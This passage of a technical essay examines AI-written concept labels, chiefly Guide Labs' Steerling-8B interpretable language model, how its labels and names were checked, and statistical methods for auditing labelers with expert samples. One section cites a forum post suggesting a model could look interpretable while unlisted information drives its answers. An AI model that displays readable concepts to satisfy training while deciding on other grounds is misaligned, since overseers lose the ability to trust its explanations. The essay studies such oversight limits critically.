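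They trained 12 pairs of labeler and student on 15 language tasks. On average, the students began at 75.1% accuracy and reached 82.5% after training, closing about 46% of the gap between the labelers' 79.2% and the ceiling of 86.3%. Students gained less on tasks where their errors initially resembled the labeler's, with a correlation of −0.85. After controlling for the difference in accuracy between labeler and student, the correlation was −0.35, so shared errors probably matter much less than the first figure suggests. These are correlations, and nobody has yet made a model's errors less similar to another's without also changing its abilities.

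Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models and found that errors became more alike as the models became more capable, even across developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern, with stronger correlations between models that share a developer or base architecture. A student therefore has a better chance of correcting the labeler's errors when the labeler comes from another model family, but this advantage may shrink as models improve. A third model may not detect the shared errors either. Goel and colleagues found that LLM judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

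### Concepts without an agreed truth

All of these experiments measure recovery against labels that the researchers accept as true. That is reasonable for "has a striped wing", but for "polite tone" the result can depend on whom they ask. Suppose a labeler agrees with one group of readers on 80% of texts and with another on 70%, and a student trained on its labels agrees with the first group on 75% and the second on 80%. If the ceiling is 90% for both groups, the student has recovered 50% of the gap when measured against the second group's labels and −50% when measured against the first's.

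The same difficulty affects the theorem on disagreement. Its proof works for any concept the student can represent, not just the true one. Disagreement with the labeler therefore guarantees that the student has moved closer to the human idea of politeness, if it can represent that idea, but also to every rival idea it can represent. Burns and colleagues explicitly assume that the intended concept is natural enough to the student for training to bring it out.

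The concept loss doesn't distinguish between these cases. If a text is labeled polite and the student scores it 0.2, the penalty is 1.6 whether readers find the text rude or the student has learned an odd concept of politeness. In a jointly trained bottleneck, the score may also have moved away from the label only because that helps predict the final answer.

Goel and colleagues compared each student with a copy trained on true labels. Their results suggest that a student's own tendencies can both correct the labeler's errors and introduce new ones. The student was right on 71.9% of the test questions where the labeler was wrong and the copy was right, but on only 42.2% of those where the labeler was right and the copy was wrong. It usually agreed with the copy, even when the copy was wrong. It did so more often when the copy was right, which is encouraging, but on a concept with no agreed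 truth, nobody could tell whether the copy was right.

### An experiment that could tell the difference

A direct test would need answers about the same texts from people, from the labeler, and from the student before it learns from the labels. Several people should read each text, so that researchers can set aside texts on which readers disagree. Researchers would then train the student on the concept labels alone, to rule out leakage from the task, and look at where its answers differ from the labeler's on new texts.

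| Who disagreed with the labeler beforehand | What a departure from the labeler would suggest |
|---|---|
| People only | The student has moved toward the human concept |
| The student only | The student has kept its own concept |
| Both | Either explanation is possible |
| Neither | Noise, or some other concept |

If the student disagreed with the labeler on 40% of the texts in the first row and 10% in the second, that would be good evidence that it had moved toward the human meaning. The reverse would suggest that it had kept its own concept. A stronger version of the experiment would first teach two copies of the student different concepts of politeness, one based on formality and one on friendliness, and then train both on the same labels. Any lasting difference between the copies would have to come from the concepts they were taught first.

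No one appears to have published this experiment for a concept bottleneck. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest equivalent. It studies ways of getting judgments from a language model without labels for the task. One of its datasets contains public statements that differ in factual accuracy and political leaning, with no correlation between the two, and the prompt specified which property to judge. Most methods found political leaning, the more prominent concept in the model, whichever property the prompt specified. On a set of online comments, they tended to find toxicity, again the most prominent concept, even when the prompt specified something else.

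Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematical solutions with political value judgments, which have no objectively correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics, but none of the methods did this reliably. Likewise, a confident score for tone may not mean that readers would agree.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a case where the model couldn't know the intended concept. The researchers counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but asked the model only which poem was better. Their method, which looks for a consistent set of answers without using human labels, did no better than guessing. A student's existing knowledge can help it recover a concept it shares with people, but a preference like this one has to come from the labels. Neither study had a labeler steering the model toward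 a different concept, so they don't show how strongly concept labels would compete with a student's existing concept.

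## A language model trained on 33,732 AI-written concepts

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced a language model with 8 billion parameters, which appears to be the largest model yet trained on AI-written concept labels. Steerling-8B learned from 1.35 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text that Atlas, the company's labeling system, had marked with concepts. It is a diffusion model, which starts from a block of masked tokens and fills them in, while most language models write one token after another.

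*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, average between 48.2% and 67.3%. A language model trained on concept labels can therefore be usable, though this one is not a leading model. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) announced an invitation-only product that runs on a version of Steerling-8B trained to follow instructions.

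### From tags to concepts

To build most of its concept vocabulary, Guide Labs sampled 6.6 million documents and split them into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 tokens for ordinary text and 256 for mathematics and code. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, which is also the project's LLM judge, then wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk. For a passage about finding rare creatures in a Pokémon game, the tags included "video-games", "how-to", "technical" and "random-generation".

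People chose the kinds of tags to request, such as topic, purpose and tone for web text, but the content of each tag came from Mistral. Guide Labs chose Mistral largely because it followed the required format. Other models repeated themselves or returned the wrong number of fields, and a 1% rate of malformed answers would have made nearly half a million chunks unusable. According to the paper, later steps can remove a redundant tag but can't recover an idea that Mistral never tagged.

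The choice of documents also shaped the vocabulary. *Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025) describes a sample of about a million documents from each of six categories, only one of which was web text. In the main training run, by contrast, web text and rewritten versions of it supplied 84% of the tokens. The balanced sample probably helps explain why 38% of the concepts concern science. That share reflects the sample more directly than it reflects the training corpus, to which the paper attributes it.

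Mistral wrote roughly 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct. An embedding model turned each distinct tag into a vector, and a standard algorithm grouped the vectors into 80,000 clusters. Mistral then rated how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, ten tags at a time. Guide Labs removed the 17,443 clusters with low ratings, more than a fifth of the total. One bad cluster contains "karrablast", "karol", "kadare" and "kalendar", which share little except their spelling. But if Mistral wrongly rated a group of related tags as unrelated, a genuine concept was removed too.

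Mistral also named the remaining clusters, using 50 to 100 tags from each, and wrote a one-sentence description of each cluster. A second embedding model found near-duplicates, and a language model wrote a new name for each merged group. In one illustration, "Machine Learning Foundations" and "Applied Machine Learning" become a single concept, so the student can no longer learn the difference from its labels. Merging reduced the list from about 62,000 concepts to about 33,600. Guide Labs then brought the total to 33,732 by adding about 80 concepts for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 related to alignment, all from separate lists it had written.

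Another, less obvious loss occurs because each distinct tag belongs to one cluster, so every chunk with that tag gets the cluster's concept. In an example from Monson and colleagues, a passage about the wobble of icy moons has the tag "theoretical-analysis", which leads to the concept "Mathematical modeling". If Mistral had given the same tag to an essay on literary theory, the essay would also be labeled "Mathematical modeling", even though the tag described it fairly.

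Guide Labs argues that the language model only names structure already in the tags and does not invent concepts. The clusters do capture regularities in millions of tags, but Mistral wrote those tags. The vocabulary therefore reflects how Mistral describes text, which may differ from how people would.

### Learning from positive-only labels

For the full training corpus, Guide Labs used a much smaller labeler, built on the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. It turns each chunk into a vector and compares it with a learned vector for each concept. The researchers trained the labeler on 2.3 million chunks, selected so that rare concepts had enough examples, and then had it label about 11 billion chunks. Steerling-8B learned from these labels, so it learned Mistral's judgments only as the smaller model reproduced them.

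The smaller model was trained on positive-only labels. A concept counted as present if one of Mistral's tags led to it, and as unknown otherwise. This makes training harder. If the loss covered only present concepts, the model could do well by marking every concept as present. Treating unknown concepts as absent would penalize it for finding concepts that Mistral had missed.

Guide Labs combines cross-entropy on the known positives with a loss designed for this problem, the non-negative positive-unlabeled loss. In the standard form, which Kiryo and colleagues published in 2017, the loss for one concept is

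$$\pi L^{+}_{\text{labeled}} + \max\left\{0,\ L^{-}_{\text{all}} - \pi L^{-}_{\text{labeled}}\right\}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of chunks that really contain the concept. $L^{+}$ is the average penalty if the right answer is yes, and $L^{-}$ the average penalty if it is no. The subscripts show whether the average covers chunks labeled with the concept or chunks in general.

Suppose 10% of chunks contain a concept, and counting "no" as the right answer for every chunk gives an average penalty of 0.30 over all chunks and 2.0 over the labeled ones. The second part of the loss is then $0.30 - 0.1\times 2.0 = 0.10$, which estimates how much of the penalty comes from chunks that lack the concept. The maximum keeps this estimate from becoming negative, which can happen when a network memorizes its examples.

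The subtraction is only valid if the labeled chunks are typical of all chunks that contain the concept. If Mistral tags legal arguments in court opinions but misses them in newspaper columns, the formula treats the columns as texts without the concept, and the labeler learns to mark the concept as absent from them. The formula also needs a value for $\pi$, which can't be estimated from positive-only labels without further assumptions.

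Steerling-8B's training effectively treats unlabeled concepts as absent, although *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) says they are unknown rather than negative. The loss it describes, like the one in the later paper, is ordinary cross-entropy against a label of 1 or 0 for every concept. Because the labeler applies cutoffs and limits the number of concepts per chunk, the student is trained to predict that a concept is absent even when it narrowly missed a cutoff or fell outside the limit.

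The labels also don't show where in a chunk a concept occurs. Steerling-8B gives each token $t$ a score $k_{c,t}$ for concept $c$, and the loss uses the combined score

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_{t}(1-k_{c,t}).$$

A single token with a score of 0.9 brings the whole chunk's score to 0.9. Many weak scores can also produce a high chunk score, as when 150 tokens at 0.01 each give 0.78. The student can therefore match the same label by finding the sentence that makes a legal argument or by giving low scores to legal-sounding words throughout the chunk.

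### Known concepts, discovered concepts and the residual

Just before an ordinary language model chooses a token, it has a vector $h$ that summarizes the text so far. Steerling-8B writes this vector as a sum of three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, sums the vectors of the known concepts, those in the Atlas vocabulary, each multiplied by the student's score for that concept. The second part, $\hat{u}$, does the same for 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no labels. The residual, $\varepsilon$, is what remains. The output layer is linear, so the score of every possible next token splits exactly into contributions from these three parts.

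Suppose "court" has a score of 6.0 as a possible next token, with 2.5 from known concepts, 2.7 from discovered concepts and 0.8 from the residual. Guide Labs' measure of concept contribution adds the absolute sizes of the first two and divides by the absolute sizes of all three, giving 87%. The average for the finished model is 87.6%. The measure doesn't separate known concepts from discovered ones, which supply more than half of the 87% in this example. It also counts concept contributions that cancel each other out. If the parts were +5, −5 and +1, the concept contribution would be 91%, even though the final score would come entirely from the residual.

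Training fits the discovered concepts to what is left of $h$ after subtracting the known concepts labeled as present. If the labeler overlooks a legal argument, the information about it stays in that remainder and ends up in the discovered concepts. A familiar idea can therefore be missing from the named part of the explanation even though the model still represents it.

Guide Labs names discovered concepts afterward, from the tokens they promote most. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes discovered concepts for British spelling, typographical errors and the word "you" in six languages. Discovered concepts mostly score between 0.20 and 0.30 on a coherence measure computed from the model, while known concepts mostly score between 0.35 and 0.45. A language model rated both groups about equally crisp, at around 7 to 8 out of 10. It rated lists of tokens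 and proposed names, so its ratings don't establish when a discovered concept becomes active in real text.

The earlier design, which Ismail and colleagues described in December 2025, had no residual, so every prediction had to pass through known or discovered concepts. When Guide Labs compared the two designs in a smaller model, training without the residual lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from about 36% to 31%. According to the February release, removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B has only a small effect on several benchmarks. The results are compatible because Steerling-8B had a residual throughout training but was discouraged from relying on it.

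### Who checked the labels

Guide Labs checked each stage with Mistral's 1-to-5 ratings, so the judge was the model that had written the tags and named the concepts.

| Labels | LLM judge's ratings | Average | Share rated 2 or higher | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's tags | 21.3 million | 3.62 | 97.5% | 50 chunks |
| Concepts inherited from those tags | 12.2 million | 3.50 | 98.0% | 50 chunks |
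| Final labeler's concepts on held-out chunks | 4.93 million | 2.94 | Not reported | None reported |

A rating of 2 counts as success, although the judge's instructions define it as "weakly present/tangentially related". Guide Labs defends the low threshold by arguing that minor details can be worth labeling. The threshold makes sense for collecting candidate tags but is less suitable for concept labels, because the student receives the same "present" label whether a chunk is about a legal argument or only touches on one.

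For the final labeler, the paper reports that 95.5% of chunks have an average rating of at least 2. A chunk can pass this threshold even if half of its labels are wrong by the judge's own standard. For example, a chunk with four concepts rated 4 and four rated 1 has an average of 2.5. Similarly, the overall average of 2.94 could mean that nearly every label is moderately relevant, or that about 65% are rated 4 and the rest are rated absent.

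The ratings may be lower because the final labeler assigned more concepts per chunk. In the published counts, it assigned about eight, while Mistral's tags led to about four. Some of the extra labels may describe tone or demographic references, but others may be content concepts that barely fit. The average rating is about 3.3 when every concept counts equally and 2.94 when every label does, which implies that the concepts assigned most often have lower ratings. The held-out chunks came from the collection enriched for rare concepts, so the average on the full corpus could differ.

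People's ratings in the first two checks were about 0.4 points higher than the judge's, and Guide Labs concludes that the judge is, if anything, too strict. This is some evidence that Mistral didn't simply approve its own work. But 50 chunks contain only about 200 concept labels, while the vocabulary has over 33,000 concepts, and the published human ratings don't cover the final labeler. These ratings could reveal a general failure in the early stages, but not which concepts are unreliable.

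None of these checks can detect concepts that the labeler missed, because the judge and the human raters saw only tags or concepts that a model had already assigned. If a chunk contained eight concepts, a labeler that found only one and rated it correctly would still pass.

The December 2025 post describes the final labeler more favorably than the later paper does. In the post, Monson and colleagues report a success rate of about 97% when comparing the labeler's predictions with "human ratings" across the 2.3 million chunks used in training, with most scores between 3.5 and 4.3. In the paper, the LLM judge provides the ratings, the chunks are new to the labeler, and most chunk averages are between 2.5 and 3.5. The paper's figures are the better guide to how the labeler labels unfamiliar text. The post also mentions adding a few artificial "absent" labels during training, but the paper describes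 the labels as positive-only throughout.

### The naming study

Guide Labs recognized that an LLM judge can't establish whether people understand the concept names, since a language model might give a convincing name to a meaningless cluster and then approve it. The company therefore ran a separate study with people. For each concept, the researchers listed the words that were unusually common in chunks labeled with it. They ranked each word $w$ by its lift,

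$$\text{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w\mid c)}{P(w)}.$$

If "plaintiff" appears in 2% of chunks labeled "legal argument" and 0.05% of all chunks, its lift is 40.

In the first phase, nine people saw only the word lists for 100 concepts. They named each list and rated how clearly its words formed one recognizable concept. The average rating was 3.52 out of 5. People recognized a concept in 55% of responses, were unsure in 27%, and found the list incoherent in 17%.

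In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |
| Deliberately generic name | 1.62 |

Mistral is evidently good at naming these concepts. The Atlas names, which it wrote from tags, did better than the human names, even though people wrote theirs for these very word lists. The comparison with names of similar concepts also shows that raters weren't simply approving any plausible name.

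But the study compares names with lists of words from chunks that the labeler chose. If the labeler counted trial reports as legal arguments, as in the earlier example, the list would still contain "judge", "verdict" and "plaintiff", and people would reasonably say that "legal argument" fits, without seeing the reports that contain no argument. The study therefore supports the names of some concepts but doesn't test whether the labeler applies them to the right texts. Guide Labs acknowledges that it didn't compare names with full documents and that individual concepts still need checking.

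### Whether alignment improves with scale

The paper claims that models become more interpretable as they grow. Guide Labs measured four properties in models trained with up to about $3\times10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, then used the trends to predict the same properties in Steerling-8B, whose training took about 250 times as many operations.

| Metric | What it compares | Predicted | Measured |
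|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | The student's concept scores with the labeler's labels | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | Known concepts with discovered ones | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | All concepts with the residual | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Known concept alignment (1 to 5, higher is better) | Concept names with the tokens they promote | 3.87 | 3.77 |

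All four improved with more computation in the smaller models, but the fitted trends explained only 50% to 73% of the variation. Concept contribution and independence measure how the model divides information among its parts, not whether a concept matches its name.

Concept loss measures agreement with the labeler, so it would penalize a student for correcting the labeler's mistakes, as students do in successful weak-to-strong training. The loss of 0.002 is also less impressive than it looks, because a model could reach 0.0022 by giving every concept in every chunk the same probability, 8 in 33,732. This assumes that the loss is an average over concepts, as its size suggests, and that chunks have about eight concepts each.

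The February release also reports that Steerling-8B detects known concepts with an AUC of 96.2%, so its scores do distinguish between chunks or between common and rare concepts. The available reference labels for this many concepts come from Atlas, so this AUC also measures agreement with the labeler. Ismail and colleagues had found that detection AUC stayed flat across three model sizes. Concept loss can still fall while AUC stays flat, because the loss depends on the exact probabilities and AUC depends only on their order. A falling loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean that larger models recognize more concepts correctly.

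Known concept alignment comes closest to measuring human meaning. Guide Labs takes the tokens that a concept's vector promotes most and asks an LLM judge, again Mistral, how well they match the concept's name and description. For a concept about academic publishers, tokens such as "Penguin", "Wiley" and "ISBN" would count as good matches. Guide Labs describes the name as "human-assigned" in the judge's instructions, although Mistral or another language model wrote nearly all the names.

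Guide Labs argues that the naming study justifies using an LLM judge here. That study showed that people can recognize concepts from words and like the Atlas names. It didn't compare Mistral's ratings with people's ratings of the same token lists, so it doesn't show how closely the two agree. Like the naming study, the metric can miss a concept whose score is high on the wrong texts, because the concept's vector can still promote suitable words.

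Taken at face value, the ratings improve quickly at first and then level off. According to the fitted curve, alignment rises from roughly 2.8 in the smallest diffusion models to 3.6 in the largest of the small ones, with an upper limit of 3.92. Steerling-8B scored 3.77, a modest gain using 250 times as much computation. During its main training run, alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and then fell to 3.73. The overlap between known and discovered concepts also grew sharply in the final third, which Guide Labs attributes partly to heavier masking and partly to how it introduced the labels.

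Early in training, Guide Labs replaced the student's concept scores with the labeler's labels before the student predicted tokens, partly to limit leakage. It reduced this replacement to half the time during the main run, and to zero by the end of a shorter second phase. In tests on a smaller model, reducing it to zero during the main run gave an alignment score of about 2.6 instead of 3.7, but did not reduce accuracy on other tasks. Alignment therefore depended on how the labels were used in training as well as on the size of the model.

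### Whether the model only looks interpretable

simulus, in *simulus shortform*, a collection of short posts on the forum LessWrong, raises a doubt about training a model's internal scores to match concept labels. The post, *Steerling-8B*, argues that such a model could appear interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. It might learn to display readable concepts because training rewards them, while other information determines the answer. The post is tentative and asks interpretability researchers for their views.

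Guide Labs argues that this problem is worse with the usual alternative, reverse engineering finished models. Adebayo (2024), in *Interpretable Intelligence*, contends that this approach has produced plausible explanations but not systems that people can reliably steer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* adds that a classifier trained on a model's internal activity can find information that the model never uses. Sparse autoencoders can also find different features when retrained with a different random seed. In Steerling-8B, the concept vocabulary is fixed before training, and the concept vectors are part of the sum that produces each output.

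Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* shows that adding concept vectors to the model's internal activity, or suppressing concepts, can change what the model writes. In a test on 72 randomly chosen concepts, Mistral rated how strongly each appeared in the output, from 0 to 2. The average was 0.03 without intervention, 0.91 when the prompt described the concept, and 1.07 when the researchers added its vector. Adding the vector produced less fluent writing than prompting did, with a quality rating of 0.97 compared with 1.59. About a third of the concepts never became active at any strength, a problem that Guide Labs links to less frequent concepts.

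The second training phase raised the steering scores to 1.25 for concept strength and 1.06 for quality. Part of this phase trained the model to respond to added concept vectors and to produce words with high lift for the concept. The improvement therefore shows that Guide Labs can train a working control, but it isn't independent evidence that the model already used the concept in the same way when writing without steering.

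The exact split of each token's score also doesn't show that the concept scores are accurate. The residual is defined as what the concepts leave out, so the three parts add up to $h$ whatever the concept scores are. If someone replaced all the known scores with random numbers and recalculated the residual, the sum would still be exact and the model would choose the same tokens. A small residual is more informative, but the discovered concepts can keep it small by capturing what the known ones miss.

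The paper distinguishes a concept's effect from the accuracy of its name. In its example, a "sports" score also contains hidden information about gender. The model's accounting can be correct about how much that score changed an answer, but the word "sports" would still be an incomplete explanation. The steering results are good evidence that concepts have some causal effect, but weaker evidence that their names are accurate, because Mistral judged the steered text and none of the four scaling metrics tests for extra information inside a known concept's score.

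One of Guide Labs' tests found that a concept can affect words outside its apparent meaning. When the researchers subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing from the output scores, words such as "Publisher" and "ISBN" became less likely, as intended. But "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the concept's vector had been lowering their scores. Guide Labs now subtracts the concept only from the scores of words it promotes, which prevents this side effect during suppression but leaves the vector unchanged.

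## What an audit of the labeler would require

Mistral's ratings of labels derived from its own tags can't show whether people would apply the concepts in the same way. To find out, an audit would start with independent human judgments. It would also test the student model, which may have learned concepts that differ from the labeler's. The methods are fairly simple, but applying them to a long vocabulary of rare concepts takes a lot of work.

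### Expert labels on a random sample

Experts should label a sample of examples without seeing the labeler's answers. If they only review labels the labeler assigned, they can find false alarms but not missed concepts, and they may accept a plausible label they would not have chosen themselves.

The experts also have to record which concepts are absent. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains that Guide Labs couldn't rely on precision and recall because its labels marked only the concepts that were present. The experts' records would show whether a concept that Mistral hadn't tagged was really absent.

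The sample should be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. When De Santis and colleagues chose images for GPT-4.1 to label, they picked half of the likely negatives at random and the other half because they resembled likely positives. Look-alikes are useful for finding false alarms, but their error rate is probably higher than that of ordinary photographs. An audit can include them if it weights each image according to its chance of selection.

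Each concept needs its own error rates, because an average can hide a concept on which the labeler fails completely. Accuracy can mislead even for a single concept, as with the rare concepts discussed earlier. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a simple keyword filter for toxic comments and ran it on about 1.7 million comments, of which about 100,000 were toxic. The filter's accuracy was nearly 95%, even though only 58% of the comments it removed were toxic and it found only 33% of all the toxic ones.

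The audit should also report error rates separately for each dialect, group of people and kind of text. In the earlier moderation example, the false-alarm rates for "insult" were 5% in one dialect and 30% in the other. About 35 friendly messages in each dialect would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 5% and 10%, the same chance would require about 430 friendly messages in each.

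### What the judgments cost

Suppose a concept's precision is about 90%, and auditors want to estimate it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The number of labels that experts must check is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2} = \frac{1.96^2\times 0.9\times 0.1}{0.05^2} \approx 139,$$

where $p$ is the expected precision and $e$ the margin of error. For all 33,732 concepts in the Guide Labs vocabulary, that comes to about 4.7 million judgments. At 30 seconds each, they would take one person roughly 20 years of full-time work. Having three experts judge each label, which would make sense for a disputed concept such as politeness, would triple the cost.

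Estimating recall requires experts to read many more texts. To estimate it with the same margin of error, they need 139 texts that actually contain the concept. If the concept is present in one text in 1,000, they have to read about 139,000 random texts to find them. Many concepts are rarer than that. The Guide Labs labeler assigns about eight concepts to each chunk, so it marks the average concept as present in only one chunk in 4,200.

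Stratified sampling reduces the cost by dividing the examples into groups, called strata, and reading more from the groups where the answer is uncertain. *AB/BA analysis* (2022), a paper on detecting spoken keywords, gives the standard rule for dividing a budget of $n$ judgments:

$$n_j = n\,\frac{w_j\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}}{\sum_i w_i\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}}.$$

Here $w_j$ is the share of examples in stratum $j$, and $p_j$ is the expected rate of whatever the auditors are counting. A stratum gets more judgments if it is large or if its rate is close to one half.

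For example, suppose 1,000 of a million texts contain a legal argument. The labeler marks 1,000 texts and is right about 900 of them, so it misses 100. Suppose also that its scores, or another model's, identify 9,000 unmarked texts as doubtful, and that these contain 90 of the 100 misses. The rule then assigns about 4,500 judgments to the doubtful texts and 15,800 to the other 990,000 unmarked texts. With the 139 judgments for precision, the total is about 20,400, or a seventh of the 139,000 needed with purely random sampling.

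This example is optimistic because it assumes the auditors know in advance where the misses are. They would probably find none in their sample of the 15,800 texts that seemed safe, but that stratum could still contain up to about 190, which would lower recall from 90% to 76%. The savings therefore depend partly on trusting the scores that sorted the texts.

Wei and colleagues achieved a smaller reduction in human judgments on real comments, halving them at best. They wanted to estimate how many toxic comments the keyword filter had let through, to within a fifth of the true number. They sorted the remaining comments by a classifier's toxicity score and used a small pilot sample to decide how many to read at each level. A poor classifier would have made the method less efficient but wouldn't have biased the estimate, because people still decided whether each comment they read was toxic. It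 is therefore fairly safe to let an AI choose what people read in an audit.

Long vocabularies also need a quicker first pass. Experts could check ten labels for each concept and flag any concept with fewer than eight correct. This would catch about 95% of the concepts whose precision is only 50%, and wrongly flag about 7% of those whose precision is 90%. It would take 337,000 judgments instead of 4.7 million, and experts could then examine the flagged concepts more thoroughly. But this pass checks only labels that the labeler assigned, so a concept with high precision and very low recall would pass.

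### Correcting AI figures with a small expert sample

Auditors can also combine a few expert judgments with many from an AI. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to do this without assuming anything about the AI's accuracy. For an average, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{\text{AI only}}\hat{Y}_i + \frac{1}{n_\ell}\sum_{\text{expert}}\left(Y_i-\hat{Y}_i\right),$$

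where $\hat{Y}_i$ is the AI's answer and $Y_i$ the expert's. There are $n_u$ examples with only an AI answer and $n_\ell$ with both. The formula takes the AI's average and corrects it by the average difference between the expert and the AI.

Suppose an LLM judge reviews 10,000 "legal argument" labels and approves 80% of them. Experts review another 200, chosen at random, and approve 140. The judge approves 160 of the same 200, so its approval rate is 10 points higher than the experts'. Subtracting those 10 points from 80% gives an estimated precision of 70%. If the judge and the experts disagree on 32 of the 200 labels, the margin of error is about 5.4 points, compared with 6.4 points from the expert judgments alone. Without the judge, getting the smaller margin would take about 74 more expert judgments.

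The method assumes that the expert-labeled examples come from the same population as the others and that the AI has not learned from them (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*). Reusing training examples makes the AI look too accurate and the margin of error too small, so expert labels used to train a model, as in VH-CBM, can't also be used to audit it. Experts skipping the examples they find hardest is also a problem. When the chance of getting an expert label depends on what the label would have been, every method that Song and colleagues tested gives biased results, including the use of expert labels alone.

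A poor judge can also make the original method less precise than using expert labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting how much the estimate depends on the AI's answers. Auditors still have to plan for enough expert labels, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that treating AI answers as expert labels leads to samples that are too small.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correcting its answers can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. If the same limit held for concept labels, the 4.7 million judgments could not fall below about 2.3 million unless the judge was more accurate than the labeler.

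Design-based supervised learning is a related method for audits that sample some texts more heavily than others. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed it for social scientists who label texts with an AI and then analyze the labels statistically. A simulation shows why they considered it necessary. With AI labels that were 90% accurate, a 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 40% of the time. For each text, their method calculates

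$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\left(Y_i-\hat{g}_i\right).$$

Here $\hat{g}_i$ is a prediction of the expert's label, based on the AI label and any other information about the text. $R_i$ is 1 if an expert read the text and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that an expert would read it. If experts read 100 of 10,000 texts at random, $\pi_i$ is 0.01. If the prediction for a text is 0.2 and an expert marks the concept "present", the text's value is $0.2 + 100\times 0.8 = 80.2$. An unread text with the same prediction has a value of 0.2.

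A value of 80.2 stands in for about 100 similar texts, 99 of which nobody read, so it makes no sense as a label for one text. Averages over many texts are still right, even if the AI labels are badly biased, as long as the auditors know every $\pi_i$ and none of them is zero. The method can correct a comparison between dialects, for example, but it can't show which labels on the unread texts are wrong.

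### Whether an AI could replace one of the experts

Experts disagree with each other, so perfect agreement is too strict a standard for a labeler. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead ask whether an AI does about as well as one more person would. The test leaves out one expert at a time and compares both that expert and the AI with the remaining experts. Let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of examples on which the AI matches the others at least as well as expert $j$ does, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which expert $j$ does at least as well as the AI. The AI wins against that expert if the data clearly support

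$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon.$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of AI labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of the people. The test needs at least three people whose collective judgment is a reasonable standard, and usually 50 to 100 examples.

The allowance makes the test more lenient than its name suggests. Suppose three radiologists and an AI look for bone spurs in 100 X-rays. Compared with each radiologist, the AI does equally well on 68 images, better on 12 and worse on 20. Then $\rho_j^f$ is 0.80 and $\rho_j^h$ is 0.88. With an allowance of 0.2, the AI wins all three comparisons and passes, although it did worse than each radiologist more often than it did better. Its labels may be acceptable for some uses, but passing the test doesn't make them as good as a radiologist's.

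The results also support testing each concept separately, because a single result for "skin lesion concepts" would have hidden the difference between color and shape. On photographs of skin lesions, every model that could process images passed on color features, such as the number of colors, but the models did poorly on shape features, such as asymmetry and irregular borders.

Calderon and colleagues' test requires the same people to label the whole sample, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by replacing one randomly chosen human label per example with the AI's and measuring how much the panel's agreement changes. By default, the test allows a 10% increase in disagreement. If human agreement is 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the AI's labels included has to be reliably above 0.67.

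Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When each model used its best prompt, they passed in 95. Every model passed when labeling restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where people agreed very closely (0.90). One dataset of photographs also had trusted reference labels, which allowed a check on the test itself. On that dataset, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

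Omar and colleagues find that about 100 examples are often enough, but a random sample of that size can miss a rare concept entirely. If a concept is present in one text in 1,000, the sample has a 90% chance of containing no case of it. The test is also uninformative when people hardly agree with each other, so they recommend using it only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Even then, an AI can pass by agreeing with the majority while disagreeing with a smaller group, so they suggest running the test within each group. No test based on human labels can detect an error that the AI shares with the human labelers.

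### Relabeling with an unrelated model

A cheaper check is to have a model from another family label the same examples. If their labels differ, at least one model departs from human usage, or the concept's definition is unclear. This check can reveal one model's peculiarities across far more examples than a team of experts could label, but it can't show which model's labels are right.

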